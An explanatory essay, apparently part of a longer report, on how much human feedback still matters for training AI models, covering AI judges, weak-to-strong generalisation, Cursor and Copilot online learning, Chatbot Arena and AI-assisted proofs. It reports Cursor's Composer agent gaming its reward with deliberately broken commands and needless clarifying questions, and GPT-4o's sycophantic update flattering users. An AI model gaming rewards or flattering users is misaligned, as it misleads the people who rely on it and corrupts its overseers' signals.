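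Human comparisons also can't reward a solution the model never produces, so the finding supports paying experts to write solutions. A developer behind the frontier can get solutions from a stronger model instead, but the developer of the strongest model can do this only for tasks where an otherwise weaker model is better. Human solutions should therefore be hardest to replace at the frontier, provided experts can still solve the problems.

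All the comparisons of models before and after training use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may understate what larger models can gain from longer training.

### When another model does the judging

Some tasks have no automatic check, but a model can judge them at a much lower cost than a person can. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), is the standard direct comparison. They used either human or AI comparisons to train models to summarise posts and hold conversations, and people liked the results about equally. Neither task required much expertise, and the study measured success by people's approval.

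Experiments on harder material had mixed results. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer did slightly better than physicians' rubrics. In the Skywork experiment, AI checking alone added almost nothing. This may be because the AI judge in the medical experiment could rely on an established reference answer, while Skywork's judges had to work out for themselves which answer was better.

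A test on school maths also shows how much a judge benefits from known answers. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) had models pick one of five solutions to each problem.

| Way of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 62.6% |
| Most common of the five answers | 69.1% |
| Best of four AI judges without special training, up to 72 billion parameters | 69.8% |
| A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on right and wrong solutions | 74.1% |
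| A perfect judge | 82.3% |

The trained judge beat models ten times its size. Its training labels came from checking final answers against an answer key, so it needed no new human judgements, but someone had to write the key first.

Lu and colleagues then used such a judge to replace the people who mark solutions step by step. After each step, it estimates the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. A program calculates the relative change,

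(estimate after the step − estimate before) / estimate before

and marks the step as wrong if the result is at or below a threshold such as −0.5. If the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, for instance, the change is −0.63 and the program marks an error. With that threshold, the method detected 90 percent of calculation errors, and 85 percent of its alarms were correct.

This removes much of the need for the 800,000 human marks that Lightman and colleagues collected, at least in school maths. But the test covered only errors in which the two sides of an equation have different values, which a program can find without any AI. Recognising a step that is valid but a poor idea is much harder.

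AI judges also become less reliable when a model trains against them for too long. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against the reward model could lead to over-optimization. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek had people write or correct training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

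### Old human labels inside new AI judges

If an AI judge learned its skill from human feedback, its labels may come indirectly from people. The judge is usually a chatbot, and chatbots learn to follow instructions such as "pick the more helpful answer" partly through RLHF. Even a pretrained model may have learned indirectly from such feedback, through chatbot answers in its training data. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add them on purpose.

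An AI judge's dependence on earlier human labels is a weak reason to hire new labellers, because once a developer has a capable judge, further judgements need only computation. The dependence matters when the work changes. A judge trained on ordinary chatbot requests may have learned little about what makes a good patent claim, and more labels from the same judge won't supply that knowledge.

In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an OpenAI experiment that shows how people can add such knowledge. They inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. A model trained on this data to point out flaws missed significantly fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike roughly estimated that achieving the same improvement through pretraining would have taken 30 times as much compute. However, the planted bugs in the test resembled those in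 the training data. When people used the model's criticism to judge real solutions, their accuracy rose on average, but by too little to rule out chance.

The experiment also offers a way to get reliable labels without judging how good the original program was. Whoever inserts a bug knows that the altered program is almost certainly worse than the original. But the planted flaws have to resemble the model's own mistakes, which Leike considers difficult to achieve.

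### Learning hard tasks from easy labels

If a model trained on easy examples also does well on hard ones, developers can avoid the expensive labels altogether. Researchers measure this by the share of the gap recovered:

(score with cheap labels − starting score) / (score with good labels on hard tasks − starting score)

Suppose a model answers 50 percent of hard questions correctly at the start, 70 percent after training on hard questions and 68 percent after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions then gives 18 of the 20 points gained by training on hard ones, or 90 percent. If a hard label costs 20 times as much as an easy one, a developer would pay 20 times as much for the last two points, and could probably spend the money better elsewhere.

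Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that training on easy data often produced most of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard data did. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions ranging from primary school science to university subjects. They also note that labels for hard questions contain more mistakes, so easy data can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about hard questions. A model can't learn university physics from primary school science, so the training most likely elicited knowledge from pretraining, and easy examples are enough to show a model what kind of answer to give.

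Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to judging by training reward models on human labels for easier competition problems and using them to score solutions to the hardest ones. This improved results on problems for which the reward models had no human labels. Judging a solution is often easier than finding it, so the ability to judge may extend to harder problems than the ability to solve.

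Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied unreliable labels instead of easy ones. As Leike explains the experiment, a small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. The researchers trained a larger model on those labels and compared it with the small model and with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

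On a range of language tasks, the large model did better than the small model whose labels it was trained on, so it didn't simply copy its supervisor's mistakes. This held even when the large model had used up to 10,000 times as much pretraining compute. But when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, it recovered little of the gap between the small model's performance and what it could have reached with correct labels. A reward model has to make the same prediction, so weak labels helped little on the task where RLHF would most need them.

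Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF with ordinary human labels will stop scaling once models are more capable than the people judging them. In 2024, he thought people could usually still tell good chatbot answers from bad ones. Small models make different mistakes from people, so the result is an analogy for human supervision, not a direct test of it. If the analogy holds, cheap labels are a poor substitute for careful ones when the task is to judge outputs, but even experts will become weak supervisors in fields where models overtake them.

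### When a hard task combines easy ones

Many hard tasks require several skills at once, and newer experiments test whether training on each skill separately is enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved models at individual maths skills, often to above 69 percent accuracy. But models that had mastered two skills still almost always failed problems that required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

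Results on puzzles are more favourable. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and problems whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that easy examples may be enough if they show the kind of combination that the hard task needs. Models first learned from worked examples and were then trained with reinforcement learning on algebra problems with three to five linked parts. They improved substantially on these problems when the worked examples included ones with two linked parts, but not at all when the examples covered only the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result in which models learned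 to combine skills without seeing them combined in examples.

A program can also build harder tasks from easier ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems with known answers into longer ones. Training on linked pairs instead of the separate problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3 to 69.4 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5 to 78.4 percent for a 30-billion-parameter model. Developers can get harder problems this way without experts to write them, but the problems are harder only because they are longer, and linking two textbook exercises won't produce a problem that depends on a new idea.

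### Which work still needs people

Each substitute does well on some tasks and poorly on others.

| Kind of task | Best substitute | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Games with fixed rules | Self-play | The rules |
| Maths with known answers, code with tests | Automatic checks | Hard problems and sound checks |
| Checkable problems the model never solves | Worked solutions from a stronger model | Solutions, when no stronger model exists |
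| Everyday writing and conversation | AI labels | Some comparisons to detect the AI judge's bias |
| Hard questions on knowledge the model already has | Easy examples with reliable labels | The easy labels, and hard questions for testing |
| Expert work that is slow to check | An AI judge with a reference answer or rubric | The answer or the criteria |
| Underspecified requests and matters of taste | None that works reliably | What the user meant, or whose taste to follow |

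Premise 4 fails for the most familiar form of human feedback, comparing two ordinary chatbot answers, and for marking answers that a program can check. It holds better for work done before the model produces anything, such as finding a problem the model can't yet solve, writing the solution or deciding what a good answer must contain. If Laboratory B spends a tenth of its budget on human judgement, it should spend most of that money on this earlier work and little on having experts score outputs one at a time.

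## Feedback from people who use and work with AI

AI developers pay for some human judgements, but they can collect many others for almost nothing because people make them to get their own work done. Programmers accept or reject a model's suggestions, chatbot users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and researchers tell a model which of its ideas to pursue.

Collaboration between a person and a model can improve the current result or the next model. Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix a bug, rejects its first attempt and tells it to check the date format. The hint leads to a better fix, but the model's weights stay the same. The model is no more capable than before, and the next engineer with the same bug will probably get the same bad first attempt. If the developer records the rejection and the hint and trains on them, the next model may check the date format without help. Only the recorded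 judgement is human feedback in the sense of the five premises.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on users' choices. The model tries to predict a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. When it shows the edit as a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Even if it showed a suggestion on only one request in ten, Cursor would get 40 million judgements a day, as many as the Skywork researchers collected from all their public sources.

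Jain and two colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns these choices into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25 percent. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show suggestions above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. One acceptance makes up for three rejections. Cursor, not its users, chooses this ratio, and it could raise the threshold to 40 percent by using rewards of 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. The real reward also depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

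Training then changes the model's weights in proportion to the average, over the recorded requests, of

reward × gradient of the log probability of what the model did

The gradient is the direction that moves the weights toward making the same action more likely. An acceptance moves them in that direction, and a rejection moves them a third as far in the opposite direction. The formula holds only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new acceptances and rejections. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

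The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Jain and colleagues don't give the accept rate, but suppose it started at 30 percent. Users would then have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49. Most of the gain therefore came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Some suggestions probably got better too. If users would have accepted about two of the 21 withheld suggestions, the new model must have gained about two acceptances elsewhere to keep the total at 30.

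Staying silent is useful on an ambiguous task. Jain and colleagues point out that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning sometimes has too little information to know what a programmer will do next. The model learned from users' choices to recognise such cases, which supports premise 3. But these figures are not evidence that it learned to write code it couldn't write before.

GitHub's Copilot assistant has a similar feature, and GitHub has published comparable figures for three releases. The last column of the table shows the product of the two changes.

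| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April model seems to predict edits better, since it made more suggestions and users still accepted a larger share. The May and November releases follow the same pattern as Cursor's.

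GitHub came to this pattern in a different way. In its reinforcement learning, a large reasoning model provides the reward by grading suggestions against written criteria. Staff regularly read the model's outputs and update the criteria when they find new kinds of unhelpful edit. GitHub uses users' choices only at the end, when it tests the most promising versions on a small share of real requests to decide which one to release. Over one summer, it tested nearly 30 candidates and found none good enough to replace the May version.

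AI feedback led to much the same result as training on users' choices, which counts against premise 4, but people still wrote the criteria and users helped to pick the winner. GitHub also found that developers disagreed about how readily the model should intervene. Some wanted fewer interruptions and others wanted it to intervene constantly, so no single threshold will suit everybody.

### From suggestions to whole tasks

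By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real use removes the need to guess how people would react, which unit tests can't measure.

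Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs the new version through its own tests to check that nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

In a test on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. The company reported these figures itself, without giving starting levels, numbers of users or margins of error. Jackson and colleagues also don't say how many cycles the improvement took. A new version every five hours makes about 34 cycles a week. If the improvement took a week, each cycle raised the share of lasting edits by less than 0.07 percent on average. The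 frequent releases are therefore poor evidence of rapid improvement.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One was to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Suppose a good result scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and the agent has a 30 percent chance of success. Trying scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken command scores 0. Tab learned to stay silent because doing nothing scored zero, but a user who has asked Composer for an edit gains nothing from a broken command. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

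Composer's other trick, which was harder to spot, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the agent could always benefit from asking more. Cursor's staff noticed the effect while monitoring how often the agent made edits, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

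This trick also makes the main result harder to interpret. An agent that asks a question whenever an edit looks risky will make fewer, safer edits, so a larger share of them will last. Cursor reported the change in the share of edits that lasted, but not in the number of edits.

Jackson and colleagues think cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done are less forgiving than a test. That seems plausible for programming, where bad code tends to cause trouble soon afterwards. They also expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Each response should then give a clearer signal, but a developer who waits hours for it can complete fewer feedback cycles.

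### When users like the wrong thing

They say their argument holds only if the reward captures what users really want. A thumbs-up can fail badly at this, as OpenAI learned in 2025. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

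OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

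For example, a user might describe a poor business plan, and the model could either flatter the user or be candid.

| | Main reward | User rating | Total, ratings count for 10% | Total, ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Neither score changes between the last two columns, but training favours flattery once ratings count for more than a third of the total. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used. In the same update, it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It suspects that several changes contributed to the flattery, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

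OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, which the much larger number of user ratings had not shown. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

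In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges tried to tell right answers from wrong ones and failed. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, accurately reported that they liked the answers, so more time or better tools would not have corrected their ratings. The episode is also a real-world case similar to reward over-optimization.

User choices can also improve a model too narrowly. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, became an influential public ranking, and companies whose models appear there receive some of the users' prompts and votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. To test how useful this data is, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the site.

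They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of examples from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

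The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the site and may reflect overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the skill the test is meant to measure. People on the site repeat some questions, and 7.3 percent of the December 2024 prompts that the researchers analysed reappeared word for word in January.

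A single outside test can't settle whether the gains come from better answers in general or from answers that suit this particular crowd, and they may be a mix of both. MMLU would not detect better explanations or better handling of complicated requests, and the ArenaHard prompts are demanding ones from real people. The copies also learned by imitating examples from the site, so the experiment measures the value of knowing what users ask and how models answer more than the value of users' votes.

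Companies can also raise their ranking without improving any model. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and that the rules let companies publish their best result and withhold the rest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points above the versions' true level. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this interest.

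### Steering a model through a proof

In all these cases the developer recorded people's choices. When a researcher guides a model through a single problem, the more immediate question is whether the model needed the help. Mathematics is an unusually good field for studying this, because a computer can check the proofs and the people involved have described what they did.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In that prompt, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took as much computation as roughly three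 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions cover 6 percent of the problems it attempted. The fully solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in one ranking compiled by AI.

A model can therefore succeed, without human guidance along the way, at mathematical research where specialists had failed for decades. Mathematicians contributed earlier, by deciding which questions were worth asking and stating them precisely. Joshua Gans, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at coming up with conjectures.

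Two of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They were a case of the Hodge conjecture and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the Riemann result used far more computation. It doesn't mean that people guided the model to either result.

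Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. Those failures, about 3,600 of them, would be the best problems for measuring how much human guidance helps. OpenAI could have the model retry half of them with a few hints from a specialist, and the other half with an equivalent amount of extra computation.

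The full Riemann hypothesis was solved six weeks later, with much more human involvement. In the summer, a team at Anthropic had told its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude soon gave up and turned to a related question, Scientific American reports. It made substantial progress, raising a known bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

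In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

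Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. From there, he writes, Claude supplied most of the surprising steps and "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had chosen the direction, much as Bogdan Grechuk did when he gave GPT-5 the steps of a method it could carry out but had not chosen.

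Alpöge acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them might make no sense. The machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. A computer checked every step using Lean, a proof language, so nobody had to judge whether those pages were right.

Alpöge's guidance may not explain why the attempt in the summer failed and the one in November succeeded, because Claude may have improved in the meantime and the later attempt may have used far more computation. The two efforts in mathematics were also not independent, since the timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. This one success shows that a specialist's steering can be part of a major discovery. To show that the steering was necessary, Anthropic would have to run the same version of Claude for as long without Alpöge's hints and see it fail.

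This steering makes the next model more capable only if the developer trains on it. The proof alone would be useful training material, since Lean can confirm that it is correct. A record of the conversations would also show the choice of approach, including the directions that Alpöge rejected. A few such records could help a great deal on problems where a model never finds the right approach by itself, much as Cai and colleagues' worked solutions helped small models. But these records would be scarce, because few people could have given Alpöge's hints, and each new model solves more problems from a single prompt, which leaves fewer where a hint makes a difference.

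## Whether the invention of RLHF sped up AI development

According to premise 5, the gains from human judgement add up to a faster frontier. The invention of RLHF is a historical test of this, and an awkward one, because it came largely from safety researchers, who work on preventing AI from doing serious harm. Many of them would prefer powerful AI to arrive later. Some of their colleagues accuse them of having brought it closer, in four steps:

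1. RLHF made language models pleasant enough to use that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, became a success.
2. ChatGPT set off a race between companies and a wave of investment in AI.
3. Without the safety researchers, this would have happened noticeably later.
4. Because the boom came early, later advances came early too.

Human feedback doesn't have to teach a model anything new for this argument to work. Elicitation is enough if the result attracts enough money.

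### Why safety researchers built it

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human choices, responded to the charge that inventing RLHF sped up AI development in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want is to train it on people's evaluations of its actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because the consequences of an action can be hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could correct it.

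Some of the proposed remedies, like RLHF, train models on human judgments. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge tasks that are too hard to judge alone. Most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 considered it impractical to train a model on such expensive evaluations. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical, so that others could start on its deeper problems. He also argues that people learn more about how a method fails by building it than by reasoning about it.

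Later research supports that last point. Wen and colleagues needed RLHF to experiment with before they could show that it trains models to mislead their judges. OpenAI has also worked on models that point out bugs to human judges, to try to improve the evaluations that RLHF depends on.

It's less clear that anybody needed RLHF as early as 2017. In the comments under his post, Christiano says the objection he finds most compelling is that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and worked on methods that suit smaller models in the meantime. Christiano had expected debate and similar techniques to become interesting with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

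### What made ChatGPT popular

Christiano's main defence was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that developers could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and could fix the obvious problems with cruder tricks. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied under the post that he was very confused by this, because RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

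That overstates the case, since OpenAI had also improved the underlying model. A closer comparison is between two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered to developers: text-davinci-002, which it had only fine-tuned, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. Another commenter had run small Turing tests with the older version and found the results unimpressive, then noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that it was much better at dialogue. The two versions may also have had different pretraining data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

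It also does not compare human feedback with no human feedback. Another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 seems to have learned by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. If that model was nearly as good as its successor, OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning but might still have needed people to judge outputs.

John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, gave a similar account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He said that somebody who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 "could have made something decently close" without reinforcement learning, but that people would have had to edit the model's own outputs over several rounds, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. Training once on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even very good answers perfectly. Christiano had thought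 that training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Schulman's account suggests that Christiano was roughly right that reinforcement learning wasn't essential, but made replacing it sound too easy.

Schulman also credits the chat format. With OpenAI's earlier models, the task was to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which confused both the model and the data labellers. Most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so with the chat format the labellers knew what to aim for and the model became more consistent. This supports a narrower version of premise 3, that human feedback becomes more useful after someone makes the task less ambiguous.

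Christiano thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to access, was designed for conversation, and appeared when the public hadn't noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in 2023 that it was easier to use than other models of similar quality, and perhaps made up slightly fewer facts. Thirty or forty friends and relatives of the staff had tried it before the release, and nobody raved about it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, admitted that the company didn't understand why ChatGPT went viral, according to Futurism.

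The reception of text-davinci-003 is only weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The model had RLHF but no chat interface, and it attracted much less attention than ChatGPT. But OpenAI released it only days before ChatGPT, so there was little time for it to attract attention.

In February 2023, Habryka thought he had found better evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method after RLHF had produced something "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not.

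A third suggestion in that exchange may reconcile the two sides. RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and companies largely consider the bad answers when deciding whether to release a product. RLHF could therefore have been important to the launch while making little difference to average quality. None of this evidence is strong, but it fits a version of the first step in which RLHF was one of several things ChatGPT needed, though something else might have replaced it.

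### Who else would have built it

Christiano was certain that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. He thought the most likely person was Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Christiano described his contribution as "mostly a case of acceleration".

Habryka was not persuaded. He pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half, which strengthens his argument. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind, so an RLHF project there wouldn't have been independent either. Habryka also thought Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped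 the idea if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial use. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman's account partly supports each of them. He told Manke that OpenAI's safety team had developed the method to align models with human preferences, and that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training. So he did not arrive at RLHF independently. But he joined because he saw its potential, and others could have seen it too. Months before ChatGPT, the blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* (2022) recommended the method even to people who cared only about capabilities, since InstructGPT had matched a model about 100 times its size.

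The head start was probably shorter than the five years between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT. Christiano tried RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving's team began a larger effort in 2018 and completed its first project in 2019. RLHF needed better language models for much of this time, so the head start should be measured by how long another team would have taken to catch up after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. That might have been a few months if repeated editing worked as well as Schulman thinks, or more than a year if the team first had to build all the infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

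Christiano's defence has a weak point. The sooner someone else would have built RLHF, the less harm the safety researchers did by building it, but also the less they gained for safety. He replies that getting RLHF early let researchers start work on the next methods, and that it pushed developers towards something cleaner and more flexible than a collection of tricks. But he admits that the next methods didn't work well with GPT-3, which makes the first benefit look small.

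### From extra money to earlier progress

Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He argued that if someone credits ChatGPT with that much and then does the same for GPT-3, the transformer, Microsoft's backing of OpenAI and so on, the effects will add up to far more than the variation in investment they are supposed to explain.

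One commenter answered that individual effects can legitimately add up to more than the total. If a company needs both of its founders, for example, each of them makes the difference between having the company and not having it. Christiano himself later raised another point in Habryka's favour, which is that the sizes of independent effects don't simply add up, because it is their squares that do. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent influences of $10 billion each would account for all of it:

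√(100 × 10²) = 100

Habryka and Christiano then mostly resolved their dispute about money. Habryka was counting $200 to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, which made $10 billion only 2 to 5 percent of the total, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major technology companies would invest about $50 billion combined; a smaller total would make the $10 billion matter more.

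They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, and because of the race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

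Both figures are guesses, but a simple model helps to show what they depend on. Suppose the same boom would have started w weeks later, and that progress during the boom is faster by a fraction b. Later advances are then delayed by

w × b / (1 + b) weeks

| Boom starts later by | Progress 20% faster in the boom | 50% faster | 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 5 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
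| 26 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 8.7 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 52 weeks | 8.7 weeks | 17.3 weeks | 26 weeks |

OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and had finished training it before ChatGPT came out. Christiano thinks GPT-4 might well have caused the same sensation if ChatGPT had not been released. If so, the absence of ChatGPT would have delayed progress by less than Habryka estimated, even if the boom doubled the pace of progress.

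But that row describes a world in which OpenAI held ChatGPT back, not one in which nobody had invented RLHF. Schulman says the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the same reinforcement learning methods as OpenAI's instruction-following models and were still sometimes "pretty unhinged". Without RLHF, GPT-4 might not have been ready to cause a sensation either. If another team had needed a year to catch up, a boom that sped up progress by only 20 percent would reach the bottom of Habryka's range.

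The model leaves out considerations on both sides. It represents a later start to the same boom, so it doesn't capture Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT would permanently increase the number of companies in the race. It also leaves out Christiano's expectation that part of any delay disappears, because easy improvements not made during the delay get made quickly afterwards. On the podcast, he guessed that a one-year slowdown would lose half to two thirds of its effect this way. The same loss would reduce the 8.7 weeks in the table's bottom row to between three and four and a half weeks.

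Christiano also argued more generally in the post that holding back RLHF would have left people underestimating AI for longer, followed by a more abrupt change when they found out. Slower early spending would also leave room for a faster increase later. This argument is plausible, but people could use it to justify almost any kind of acceleration, and Christiano doesn't take it that far. By late 2023 he was saying that slower AI development would be good on balance. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though much less harm than a general speed-up, because it had also got governments and the public to start preparing.

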